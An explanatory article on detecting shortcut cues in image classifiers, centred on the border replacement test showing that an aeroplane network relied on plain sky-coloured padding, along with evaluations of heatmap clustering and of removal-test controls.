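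The method ranked the backdoored pictures perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. For the shortcut, the AUC was barely above 0.5. Anders and colleagues explain that the patch is often the only thing in a backdoored picture that supports the label, whereas a patched aeroplane still has wings, so the shortcut stands out less from the correct evidence. A network that ignored the patch would also be expected to give an AUC near 0.5, so this experiment is weaker evidence about detection than the one with coloured digits.

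SpRAy favours cues that stay in one place, because it compares heatmaps cell by cell or pixel by pixel. Two heatmaps with a bright bottom left corner count as similar, but if the same watermark is at the top of one picture and in the middle of another, their heatmaps count as very different. Padding and frames are almost ideal for SpRAy, because they are always at the edge. Anders and colleagues also tried the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes in two heatmaps regardless of position or rotation. It grouped the faces of great grey owls, among other things, but the researchers found its clusters much harder to interpret and returned to the original measure for the rest of their analysis.

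### Do explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Heatmaps became known as a way to discover shortcuts after successes such as the horse tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps deserve this reputation, using models whose faults they had created themselves. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

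The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted three kinds of cue: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned a cue, they ran an insertion test on many pictures. They added the cue to pictures that the model had not assigned to the linked class, and the fraction that switched to that class was the model's spurious score. They called a model a "spurious model" if it scored above 0.85 for any cue, and a "normal model" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

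The researchers then compared heatmaps from the spurious and normal models. To test for a known cue, they used pictures that contained it and checked whether the heatmaps highlighted it. This worked for the tag and the stripes but was less effective for the blur. To test for an unknown cue, they used pictures without it, because somebody who hasn't thought of a hospital tag may have no tagged pictures to examine. If both models produce similar heatmaps for such pictures, the engineer sees no sign of the fault. None of the methods reliably revealed it in this test.

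Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps could give false alarms, indicating that a model relied on a cue when the insertion test had shown that it did not. A bright edge in a heatmap may likewise be a false alarm. To confirm a suspected visible cue, they advise using pictures that contain it and making heatmaps for the class that the cue accompanies. For padding, that means making heatmaps of the aeroplane score on padded pictures.

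The researchers also asked about 200 people, roughly half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw the most influential training pictures, and some saw the results of concept activation, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user has chosen. A control group saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned. Among those who had, only concept activation helped, and only with visible cues.

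These results are strong evidence against relying on inspecting a few heatmaps by eye. Experts who had helped to develop LRP overlooked the aeroplane padding, which supports the same conclusion. The results are weaker evidence against SpRAy, because the heatmap methods in the study were all based on gradients and none grouped heatmaps across a whole class. The test for unknown cues also used only pictures without the cue, whereas a search through all the VOC horse pictures was bound to include tagged ones. SpRAy would fail on a collection in which the cue never appeared, such as hospital pictures from which someone had already cropped the tags.

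*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a direct reply, subtitled "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations". It also evaluates explanations by comparing models that rely on a spurious cue with models that don't, and it proposes a score that works for every type of explanation. Even with a good score, the engineer couldn't make this comparison herself, because it requires both a good model and a faulty one, and she has only one model. A person also might not notice a difference that a program can measure.

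### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly moved away from single heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) argues that most heatmap analyses examine one picture at a time, and that SpRAy, which does not, still lacks a statistical test, so a person who sees a cluster can't tell how likely it is to have arisen by chance. The paper's method, OSCAR, divides every picture into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to the model, and compares the rankings across sets of three models. It then uses permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

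Dividing all the pictures into the same blocks works for padding but not for a cue whose position varies from picture to picture. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) raises this objection to pooling heatmaps over a dataset, which relies on the shortcut being in the same place in every picture. Its approach allows for several groups of shortcuts, but it starts from known sensitive attributes of the people or things shown, so it is less useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

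Newer experiments with planted cues also vary how common the cue is in training and check whether the explanations change with it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the dog, ship and car classes from CIFAR-10. The researchers put a patch on some of the training pictures and later added the same patch to test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network mistook more of those ships for dogs, and more of the pixels ranked most important fell inside the patch. The explanations came from a method that connects a prediction to parts of the training pictures, so the result doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps would do as well. The researchers also knew where the patch was, so the result doesn't show that the method would help someone find an unknown cue.

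*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar design, raising the frequency of a planted shortcut from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. It looks at the importance that an explanation gives to the real contents of the picture, which should fall as the classifier relies more on the shortcut. If that importance stayed the same, the explanation would not be describing the classifier's behaviour. Such experiments can show that an explanation method is unreliable, but a method that passes might still miss a cue that nobody planted.

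*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) is the most direct recent check on SpRAy. Many methods for repairing a classifier require labels showing which training pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender ran such methods once with the correct labels and once with labels obtained through SpRAy. They used small datasets in which the cue almost always accompanied the class, as can happen with medical pictures. They report that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and severe imbalance, but they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the pictures by hand.

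The way SpRAy builds its graph suggests why imbalance is a problem. With k set to 10, SpRAy links every heatmap to at least ten others. A group of ten or fewer pictures can't be separate from the rest, because each member has at most nine others of its kind to link to. A cue that appears in every picture could also be missed. If every aeroplane picture had a white frame and the classifier relied on it, all the heatmaps would show the frame. They could then form a single cluster with no second strategy to compare it with, and the eigenvalues would look like those of a classifier that always used the wings. SpRAy works best when a cue appears in a sizeable part of a class but not in all of it, like the tag on a fifth of the horses.

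### A location is not yet an explanation

A heatmap shows which pixels were relevant, but not which of their properties mattered. Suppose the heatmap for an aeroplane picture is bright along the top edge, where a program has added plain blue padding. The network may have responded to the blue colour, the lack of texture, the straight line where the padding meets the photograph, or the absence of trees and roofs.

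The usual way of making heatmaps discards information that could help reveal a cue. LRP gives each pixel separate relevance values for red, green and blue, and programs normally add them together. Anders and colleagues kept them separate for the coloured digits because colour was the cue. Blur is harder to find than colour because it isn't in any particular pixel. A heatmap that highlights a grassy background looks much the same whether the classifier used the grass or its blur. This may be why the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested did worse on blur than on tags.

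Someone also has to decide whether a cluster shows a fault. When Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to the inner layers of VGG16, the two most distinct clusters for "swimming trunks" contained pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with trunks. A program that reported only the most distinct cluster would have missed the third. People can also disagree about what counts as a fault. Anders and colleagues regard the pasted puzzle patterns as artefacts, but a photograph with a puzzle pattern over it could also count as a picture of a jigsaw puzzle.

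A tester can separate the possible explanations for the padding's effect by keeping the photograph the same and changing only the padding. If the network relies on blue, its aeroplane score should fall when the padding is plain red, but if it relies only on a lack of texture, the score should not change until the padding has a pattern.

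## How did replacing borders show that an aeroplane classifier was reading the padding?

The aeroplane network accepted only square pictures, but most photographs are oblong, so Lapuschkin and colleagues padded wide photographs above and below with copies of their edge pixels. In the border replacement test, described in the appendix to their 2019 paper, they replaced this padding with other content and left the photograph unchanged. The aeroplane score changed, and how much it changed with different fills indicated what the network was responding to.

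Padding of this kind is routine. *List of transforms for data augmentation in CV*, a page in the fastai library's documentation, lists three ways to fill in missing pixels: with black, with the nearest border pixel, or with a mirror image of the picture next to the border. A developer chooses between them by changing one word of code, and can easily do this without considering what a classifier might learn from the padding.

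### From an oblong photograph to a square input

To prepare each photograph, a program shrank it until its longest side was 256 pixels, repeated the border pixels until the picture measured 256 by 256, and gave the network only the central 227 by 227 pixels.

For example, a photograph 500 pixels wide and 333 high shrinks to 256 by 170 pixels, so it needs 86 rows of padding to become square, 43 above and 43 below. The central cut then removes 29 rows, 14 from one end and 15 from the other. That leaves 57 rows of padding, about 28 at each end, which is a quarter of the 227 rows the network receives.

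The share depends only on the photograph's shape. If r is the short side divided by the long side, then

share of padding = 1 − (256/227) × r

as long as r is below 227/256, or about 0.89. In squarer photographs, the central cut removes all the padding.

| Photograph | Height after shrinking | Rows of padding in the input | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 250 | 128 | 99 | 44% |
| 500 × 333 | 170 | 57 | 25% |
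| 500 × 375 | 192 | 35 | 15% |
| 500 × 450 | 230 | 0 | 0% |

Each edge pixel repeats straight outwards, so every column of the padding above a wide photograph has a single colour. If the top row of the photograph is clear sky, the padding is a plain blue band, and if it crosses a tree and a roof, the padding has vertical stripes in the colours of both. Copying therefore magnifies the edge of the photograph. In the 500 by 333 example, one row of pixels fills about 28 rows of the input, as much space as the top sixth of the photograph.

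This padding was present throughout the network's training on the VOC pictures. The program cut five squares from each padded picture, one at each corner and one in the middle, and added a left-to-right mirror image of each, which turned 11,530 pictures into 115,300 training samples. The corner squares divide the padding unevenly, with 43 rows at one end and 14 at the other in the example, but the total is still 57. Mirroring moves a copyright tag to the opposite corner but leaves the top and bottom bands in place, so it couldn't weaken the link between blue bands and aeroplanes. Training ran for 15,000 steps of 256 samples each, so the network processed every sample about 33 times.

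### A cluster of heatmaps lit at the top and bottom

In the example aeroplane heatmaps that Lapuschkin and colleagues show, the network's relevance is generally concentrated on the body of the aeroplane, while the Fisher vector classifier also uses the sky in the two upper quarters of the picture. Such examples would have given a person little reason to suspect the network, and the group's own inspection by eye had missed the padding.

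Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy, which groups heatmaps by where their relevance lies. When they ranked the twenty classes by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's heatmaps, "aeroplane" came third. It also had unusually large gaps between several of its smallest eigenvalues, which suggested that the network had more than one strategy for the class. They then used t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. One small cluster contained aeroplanes in front of blue sky, and its heatmaps had strong relevance along the top and bottom borders.

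The cluster was weak evidence by itself, because the aeroplane photographs also fall into groups when SpRAy compares the pictures instead of the heatmaps. About half show aeroplanes in flight against a clear blue sky, and the others show aeroplanes on the ground, with runways and airport buildings. The heatmaps might have formed a cluster only because the photographs were alike. The position of the relevance was stronger evidence, since much of it lay on rows that a program had added as padding.

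The padding was also large enough to show up clearly on SpRAy's grid. On a 500 by 333 photograph, it fills about two and a half of the grid's 20 rows at the top and the same number at the bottom.

Heatmaps alone, however many agreed, could not show that the classifier was using the padding. A plain band with a straight edge stands out, and a heatmap may highlight features that stand out whether or not they carry information about the class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) raised this doubt about heatmaps in general and tested it by training networks on three versions of a two-class task: one without watermarks, one with translucent watermarks that correlated with the class, and one with watermarks unrelated to it. Changing the padding and measuring the class score avoids the problem because it doesn't use a heatmap.

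### Six ways to make a picture square

Lapuschkin and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the network had learned to treat a border without structure as a characteristic of aeroplanes. They prepared the VOC test pictures in six ways and recorded the aeroplane score each time. Copied border pixels, the method used in training, served as the baseline. For each of the other methods, they calculated the average change from that baseline:

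Δ(fill) = (1/N) × Σ [f(xᵢ with the new fill) − f(xᵢ with copied pixels)]

Here f is the aeroplane score, xᵢ is one of the N pictures, and a negative Δ means the new fill lowered the score. The calculation compares each picture's score with the old fill to its score with the new one, so it doesn't matter that some aeroplanes are easier to recognise than others.

The aeroplane score is easier to interpret because the network had no softmax, the step in many classifiers that turns class scores into probabilities adding up to 1. With a softmax, the aeroplane probability can fall just because the new border raises the score of another class. Lapuschkin and colleagues had removed the softmax before training, since a VOC picture can show several kinds of object at once. A fall in the aeroplane score therefore could not be a side effect of a rise in another class's score.

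For each method, the table gives the result we would expect if a plain border raises the aeroplane score, and the average result for pictures of aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues plot the averages in a chart and compare them in the text without giving numbers.

| Method | What fills the border | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| copied border | the nearest edge pixel, repeated | baseline | baseline |
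| mirror | a reflection of the photograph | a fall where the reflection contains clouds or objects | a fall |
| crop | nothing; only the central square remains | a fall where the new edges contain structure | a fall, larger than for sky blue |
| sky blue | one blue taken from a test picture | little change | a small fall |
| random colour | one colour, chosen at random for each picture | little change, if any plain colour will do | a considerably larger fall than for sky blue |
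| random noise | a random value for every pixel | a large fall | the largest fall of all |

The crop changes more than the border, so it does not belong with the other methods. The largest central square of a 500 by 333 photograph is 333 pixels wide, so the crop discards a third of the width, which could include an aeroplane's nose and tail. Everything that remains appears one and a half times as large. The aeroplane score fell, but this could be due to the missing padding, the missing parts of the aeroplane or the larger size.

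Mirror padding leaves the photograph unchanged, but the new border depends heavily on the picture. In a 500 by 333 photograph, the visible part of the border reflects roughly the top and bottom sixths. If those parts show clear sky, the reflection is nearly the same as copied pixels, and the hypothesis predicts almost no change. If they contain clouds, so does the border. An average over all the aeroplane pictures mixes these cases, so mirror padding is a weak test of the hypothesis.

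The three artificial fills are more informative because the tester decides exactly what they contain. Random colour and random noise are equally unrelated to the photograph, but only noise has texture. The aeroplane score fell further with noise than with random colour, which supports the idea that the network responded to a lack of texture. Random colour and sky blue are both plain and differ only in colour. The score fell considerably further with random colour than with sky blue, so the colour mattered as well.

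That second comparison goes against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that any plain border means "aeroplane". The results fit a network that responds most strongly to borders that are both plain and the colour of sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise conclude that the cue is uniform areas of sky-like colour.

The difference in score between the two plain fills may come partly from the seam between the photograph and the band, as well as from the band's colour. An orange band meets a blue sky at a sharper line than a blue band does, and in the example heatmaps the network reacted strongly to the transition between two plain areas under both the sky-blue and the random-colour fill. A tester could check whether the seam matters by blending the photograph gradually into the band, or by drawing a thin line between the photograph and a band of exactly matching blue.

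### What the heatmaps showed under each fill

Lapuschkin and colleagues also made new heatmaps for some of the altered pictures. With noise in the border, the positive relevance there disappeared and the aeroplane score dropped sharply. The middle of the heatmap, which covers the photograph, stayed almost the same.

Here is an invented example of how both can be true. Suppose a picture with copied padding has an aeroplane score of 8, of which LRP attributes 5 to the photograph and 3 to the border. When noise replaces the padding, the photograph still contributes 5, but the border contributes −2, so the score is 3. The score has fallen by more than half, and the whole drop comes from the border. If the noise had instead changed how the network processed the whole picture, the relevance on the wings and fuselage would probably have changed too.

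Sky-blue padding instead strengthened the relevance at the border of the heatmaps, and in some cases produced it where there had been none, even though the blue did not match the sky in the photograph. In both example pictures, the score was also slightly higher than with copied pixels.

The two examples are atypical in that respect, since sky blue lowered the score on average. That average may combine two different effects. An aeroplane in flight usually has a plain blue border already, so a different blue can add little and may introduce a seam. An aeroplane parked in front of a terminal may have a striped border, and the hypothesis predicts that plain blue would raise its score. Separate averages for aeroplanes in the air and on the ground would have tested this directly, but Lapuschkin and colleagues report only the average over all aeroplane pictures.

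### Adding a blue border to pictures without aeroplanes

Replacing the plain band around an aeroplane picture with noise is a removal test. The score might have fallen because the input was strange, since the network had trained on borders of copied pixels and had never seen one made of noise. An insertion test is less open to this objection because the score is expected to rise.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore ran the same six methods on all the test pictures without an aeroplane and recorded the aeroplane score. These pictures tend to have more structure at the edges, such as furniture, trees or buildings, so copying their edge pixels into the border produces stripes. If the network responds to plain, sky-coloured borders, replacing the stripes with sky blue should make a picture of a bus or a dog score higher for "aeroplane".

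The aeroplane score rose, as predicted. A constant border colour that suited the hypothesis raised it comparatively strongly, while mirror padding, cropping and noise lowered it. In the heatmaps for the example pictures, parts of the objects counted as evidence against an aeroplane, and the plain bands counted as evidence for one.

The best evidence in the experiment is that a plain blue border raised the aeroplane score and a noisy one lowered it. A border could well lower a class score just by being strange, but that would not easily explain why the plain blue one raised it. The score also rose in pictures with no aeroplane, so the blue border cannot have worked by making a real aeroplane easier to see.

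The border test is weaker in one way than the insertion test on the horse classifier, which changed the answer for the sports car. For the aeroplane network, Lapuschkin and colleagues report a change in the average score, but not how many pictures without aeroplanes were labelled "aeroplane". A blue border could considerably raise a bus's very low aeroplane score and still leave it far below the cut-off.

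### Why the top and bottom mattered more than the sides

Wide photographs need padding above and below, while tall ones need it at the sides. In the heatmaps for aeroplane pictures, relevance was strongest along the top and bottom edges and weak at the sides. To check whether the scores showed the same pattern, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the pictures without aeroplanes into about 3,800 in landscape format and about 900 in portrait format. On average, constant padding raised the aeroplane score less at the sides than above and below.

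Their explanation is that photographing an aeroplane in the sky requires tilting the camera upwards, which moves roofs and other things near the ground out of the frame. Empty top and bottom edges are therefore a good sign that the camera was pointing at the sky. Empty sides are weaker evidence, because tilting the camera doesn't remove objects to the left or right.

Another possible explanation is that the network had few chances to learn that blue bands at the sides go with aeroplanes, because aeroplanes are long and low and people mostly photograph them in landscape format. The landscape and portrait groups also contain different photographs, with about four landscape pictures to every portrait one. Portrait pictures probably show different things and may need a different amount of padding.

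A tester could remove most of these differences by starting with square photographs. The program would shrink each photograph without stretching it and make two versions, one with blue bands above and below and one with bands of the same blue and the same width at the sides. Both versions would contain the same photograph at the same size, with the same amount of padding. If the bands above and below still raised the aeroplane score more, the difference would have to come from what the network had learned about position. It could have learned this from the tilt of the camera or from the shortage of portrait-format aeroplane pictures. Counting those pictures in the training set would help to decide between the two explanations.

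### Padding, or just plain sky?

The network could have learned to respond to padding in particular, or to any plain area at the edge of the input. If it responds only to padding, the problem disappears with square pictures, which need no padding. But if it responds to any plain edge, real blue sky at the edge of a square photograph has the same effect as a blue band.

The Fisher vector classifier accepts pictures of any shape, so it needs no padding. A plain background also raised its aeroplane score, mainly in the top half of the picture and especially in the top left quarter. Objects that hid the sky, including trees and even parts of the aeroplane, received negative relevance. So classifiers trained on the VOC photographs learn to connect a plain background with aeroplanes even without padding. The padding gave the neural network a larger and more uniform version of the same cue, in a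 fixed place.

Lapuschkin and colleagues seem to have the broader possibility in mind when they warn that a camera system watching the sky might produce many false positives if it used this network. An empty blue sky has plain edges at the top and bottom and no objects that would lower the aeroplane score. They did not report testing the network on photographs of empty sky, which would be a quick way to check the warning. Square photographs would be best, because they need no padding that could influence the score.

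It is also uncertain when the network learned the cue. In the main text, Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the padding artefact to the final phase of training, on the VOC pictures. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they write that the reaction to seams between plain areas raises questions about padding during the earlier training on ImageNet. Testing the earlier version of the network could answer this, because ImageNet has an airliner class. If replacing the border with noise barely affected its airliner score, the later training would be the more likely source.

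### How much did the network depend on the border?

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the effect of changing the padding as strong in the published paper, but the border was only one of the network's cues. In the appendix, they conclude that the network detects aeroplanes "in part" by plain areas at the top and bottom of the image. They infer from the network's low outside-to-inside relevance ratio for aeroplanes that the border artefact occurs consistently but does not dominate.

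By the strict definition, this network is a Clever Hans predictor only for aeroplanes that it would miss without the blue border. For aeroplanes that it would recognise anyway, the border raises a score that was already high enough. The average change in score doesn't show how many aeroplanes fall into each group.

The average change in the aeroplane pictures' scores also isn't enough to work out what would happen to the AP of 88.08 percent, because AP depends on the order of the pictures. For example, a test set might contain two aeroplanes that score 2 and 1, and a bird, a boat and a horse that score 0.2, −0.5 and −1. The aeroplanes are in the top two places, so the AP is 100 percent. If noise lowers all five scores by 1.5, the order and the AP stay the same. If noise lowers the aeroplanes' scores by 1.5 but the others by only 0.1, the bird moves ahead of the second aeroplane and the AP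 drops to 83 percent.

In the real experiment, noise lowered the aeroplane score for both kinds of picture, so some of the effect on the ranking would have cancelled out. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report AP for each fill, though they could have calculated it from the scores they had already collected.

They also do not report a retrained control, which would help to separate the effect of the cue from the effect of an unfamiliar border. A tester could build one by training a second network in the same way, but with black padding on every picture. The black bands would carry no information about the class beyond the photograph's shape, and noise would be as unfamiliar to this network as to the original. If noise lowered the aeroplane score by 3 points in the original network and by 1 in the control, unfamiliarity would plausibly account for about 1 of the 3 points, and what the original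 had learned from copied borders would account for the other 2. This calculation assumes that the two networks' scores are on similar scales, which the tester would have to check.

Comparing photographs with different amounts of padding is another check, and it requires no training. Noise replaces 44 percent of the input for a 500 by 250 photograph but only 15 percent for a 500 by 375 one, so the score should generally change more for longer, narrower photographs. The central crop removes the whole border from a 500 by 450 photograph, so copied pixels, mirror padding, plain colour and noise should all produce identical inputs. Any difference between their scores would indicate a software error.

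### How to run a border replacement test

Lapuschkin and colleagues published the trained network in the Caffe Model Zoo, a collection of networks for the Caffe software library, and the VOC pictures are also public. The same procedure works for any classifier whose class scores are accessible. The steps below follow their experiment and add the checks on AP, repeated random fills and a control network.

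1. **Find the padding.** Follow the preparation program step by step and record which pixels of the final input come from the photograph and which come from the program. Do this after the last crop, because a crop may remove some or all of the padding.
2. **Write down the hypothesis and its predictions.** For example: "A plain, sky-coloured border raises the aeroplane score, so noise should lower it for aeroplanes and sky blue should raise it for other pictures."
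3. **Choose two sets of test pictures**, one with the object and one without. Keep nearly square pictures separate, to use as a check on the software.
4. **Make several versions of every picture.** Use the original fill, a mirror image, a plain colour that fits the hypothesis, a random plain colour and random noise. Subtract one version from another to confirm that the pixels of the photograph are identical. If you include a central crop, report it separately, since it also changes the photograph.
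5. **Record the class score for every version**, before any softmax or cut-off. Repeat the random colours and the noise with several different draws, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky pattern.
6. **Subtract the score with the original fill from the score with each new fill**, picture by picture. Report the average change and how much it varies between pictures.
7. **Divide the results by anything that might matter**, such as landscape and portrait format, the share of padding, or whether an aeroplane is in the air or on the ground.
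8. **Calculate AP for each fill over the whole test set**, and count how many answers change in each direction.
9. **Make heatmaps for a sample of pictures under each fill.** Check whether the relevance at the border changes while the relevance on the photograph stays the same.
10. **Train a control network** with padding that is the same for every class, and repeat the test on it. Compare the change in its scores with the change in the original network's scores.

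## What does a change in the score prove?

If noise in the padding lowers the aeroplane score, the network may have been relying on a plain blue border. It may also do badly on any picture with strips of noise in it, or react to the edge where the fill meets the photograph. The fill may look like something the network has learned to recognise, or the new border may have changed the size or the visible parts of the object. These explanations predict slightly different results, so a tester can often separate them with the right control.

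### Pictures with the object and pictures without it

The cheapest control uses scores that the border replacement test has already produced. For each new fill, the tester takes Δ, the average change in the score from the original fill, separately for target pictures, which show the object, and for non-target pictures, which don't. She then subtracts one change from the other:

D = Δ_target − Δ_non-target

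If a new border lowers every score by the same amount, D is 0.

The table gives mean aeroplane scores for three invented networks. The original fill copies edge pixels, which produces plain blue bands on most aeroplane pictures and stripes on most others.

| Network | Pictures | Copied pixels | Noise | Sky blue | Change with noise | Change with blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses blue borders as a cue | aeroplane | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
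| | other | −4.0 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| loses points with any new border | aeroplane | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| | other | −4.0 | −5.5 | −4.8 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| gives weaker scores with any new border | aeroplane | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| | other | −4.0 | −2.0 | −3.6 | +2.0 | +0.4 |

For the network that uses blue borders, D is −3.0 − (−0.5) = −2.5 with noise and 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3 with blue. Noise removes the cue from the aeroplane pictures, which had it, and blue adds it to the other pictures, most of which lacked it. D is negative in both cases, so a tester should also report the two changes used to calculate it.

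For the network that loses points with any new border, D is 0 with both fills. Someone who tested only aeroplane pictures would have seen the score fall by 1.5 with the noise fill and might have reported a cue that wasn't there.

The last network shows that D can also be misleading. Noise halves all its scores and blue reduces them by a tenth, so D is −5.0 with noise and −1.0 with blue, although the network has no border cue. This could easily happen in practice, because a distracting border may weaken the evidence against an aeroplane as well as the evidence for one.

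Testing other classes shows whether the drop in score is specific to aeroplanes. If noise in the border also halves the bus score of bus pictures and the horse score of horse pictures, the drop is not specific to aeroplanes. A network that uses blue borders only for aeroplanes should lose much less of its bus score on bus pictures.

### Pictures unlike any in training

An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data, and a network may react to it unpredictably. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image-classification network, fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent.

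They then trained networks from scratch on pictures altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 percent on altered test pictures. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to classify the pictures. The original network had lost 76 points, and retraining recovered 63 of them, which suggests that missing information caused only about 13 points of the loss.

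A noisy border is milder than this because it leaves the photograph whole. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment closer to a border test. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet pictures and recorded how often a ResNet-50 changed its answer. The answers changed rapidly, even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the model's new answers mostly had little to do with what the picture showed.

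Padding on a 500 by 333 photograph also takes up a quarter of the image, but it forms two solid bands, while Jain and colleagues scattered their squares across the object. They found a smaller effect with very large squares, so a band at the edge probably disturbs a network less than small squares covering the same area.

Jain and colleagues call this problem missingness bias. A network responds to the pixels that replace a missing region, but the tester wants to know how it would respond without the region. This bias can make a removal test useless. They used LIME, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to a class score by switching parts off in many combinations. They blacked out the parts that LIME ranked highest for the ResNet, then repeated the test with three other rankings. One came from a second copy of the network with a different random start, one came from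 a different type of network, and one was random. All four rankings changed the ResNet's answers at roughly the same rate.

A tester who tried only the first ranking would have seen the answers change and taken this as confirmation. The random ranking showed that the test would have "confirmed" any ranking. In a border test, classes with no suspected border cue can provide the same check, since the noise covers the same part of the picture for a bus as for an aeroplane.

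### When the fill looks like something

When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each picture at random, the ResNet's predictions clustered in a few of the 1,000 classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Black squares on a photograph look rather like a crossword. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses this example to argue that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information.

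In this experiment, the crossword score rose as black squares replaced more of the image. The black squares themselves raised the score, but someone measuring it might have concluded that the missing parts had counted against "crossword".

Jain and colleagues also tried the average colour of the dataset, one random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, but the results closely matched those for black. The fills in the aeroplane test include both of these random ones. Blurring caused less bias but left information behind, and people could still roughly recognise pictures that were blurred all over. It would be a particularly poor choice for padding, because a blue band stays blue when blurred.

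The details of an explanation can also depend on the fill colour. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight colours, and the lists of highest-ranked parts agreed between colours only slightly more than random lists would. A result from a single fill is therefore weak evidence. If noise, a chequerboard and a photograph of gravel all lower the aeroplane score, it is unlikely that all three do so because they happen to resemble something else.

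A vision transformer can be tested without a fill. It cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can delete the ones that cover the padding. When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens this way, a transformer of about the same size as the ResNet mostly kept its original predictions, even with large parts of the picture missing.

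Patches rarely line up exactly with the padding. If the padding at the top is 28 rows deep and each patch covers 16 rows, deleting every patch that touches the padding removes 32 rows, including four from the photograph. A tester can avoid this by choosing photographs whose padding is a multiple of 16 rows deep.

Deleting tokens works as a control only in removal tests, because an insertion test needs something to insert. It also can't be used on a convolutional network like the one in the aeroplane experiment, which needs a complete rectangle of pixels. Testing a transformer trained on the same pictures would show whether the transformer had learned the cue, not whether the convolutional network had.

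### Training again with the new border

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a general remedy, which they called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). To evaluate a heatmap method, they replaced the pixels it ranked highest in both the training and test images, trained a network from scratch, and measured its accuracy. They repeated the training five times for each setting because networks differ slightly between runs.

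The first test of the idea used artificial data with 16 measurements, only four of which were related to the label. The 12 unrelated measurements were deleted first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as if those measurements had mattered, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

A tester could do the same with padding by training a second network with noise around every picture. If the second network matched the original's AP for aeroplanes, the photographs alone would contain enough information to recognise them. The original network might still have used the border, because training favours whatever cue is easiest to learn. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model from the original.

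A drop in accuracy after retraining would be ambiguous too, because that accuracy depends on what the remaining data contains. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small example with two features, each 0 or 1 at random, and a label that always equals the first. If the first feature is deleted from all the data, any retrained model can only guess, whatever the original model relied on.

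The change in score also depends on the shape of the deleted area. In a 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71 percent when they deleted scattered pixels and 28 percent when they deleted a single rectangle, although both were placed at random. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the remaining pixels can supply much of the information lost when scattered pixels are deleted, but they can't replace a bird's head deleted by a rectangle. Song and colleagues also found that blurring a heatmap, which can't add information about the network, improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

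In the border test, retraining is most useful for measuring how unfamiliar the altered images are to the network, which is the purpose of the control network with black padding. Jain and colleagues similarly trained a ResNet on pictures with a random half of the squares blacked out. The LIME test then worked as it should, and following the network's own ranking changed its answers faster than following the other rankings did. Training with random borders, however, would break the link between blue borders and aeroplanes that the tester wants to study.

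### Changes to the photograph and the seam

Cropping and mirroring are the fills most likely to change the object as well as the border. Even a slight crop can change a network's output. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) show examples from a network that marks the most eye-catching parts of a picture. After the crop, it marked different parts, although the things in the picture looked the same.

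A tester can use the VOC bounding boxes to choose photographs in which the whole aeroplane lies inside the central square, so that cropping can't remove a nose or a tail. Any change in the score must then come from the larger scale, the lost background or the missing border, so the control is only partial. For mirror padding, she can leave out pictures whose boxes come close to the edge, because the reflection might add a second tail fin.

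Replacing the border with copied pixels, noise or a plain colour leaves the photograph unchanged, along with the position and width of the bands. The bands therefore still reveal whether the photograph was wide or tall. If most aeroplane photographs are wide, a network could use the bands' position and width to recognise aeroplanes, and its score might not change when noise replaced a blue border. A border test that finds no effect therefore shows only that the border's content had no effect. Adding bands to square photographs would remove the link between the photograph's shape and the padding.

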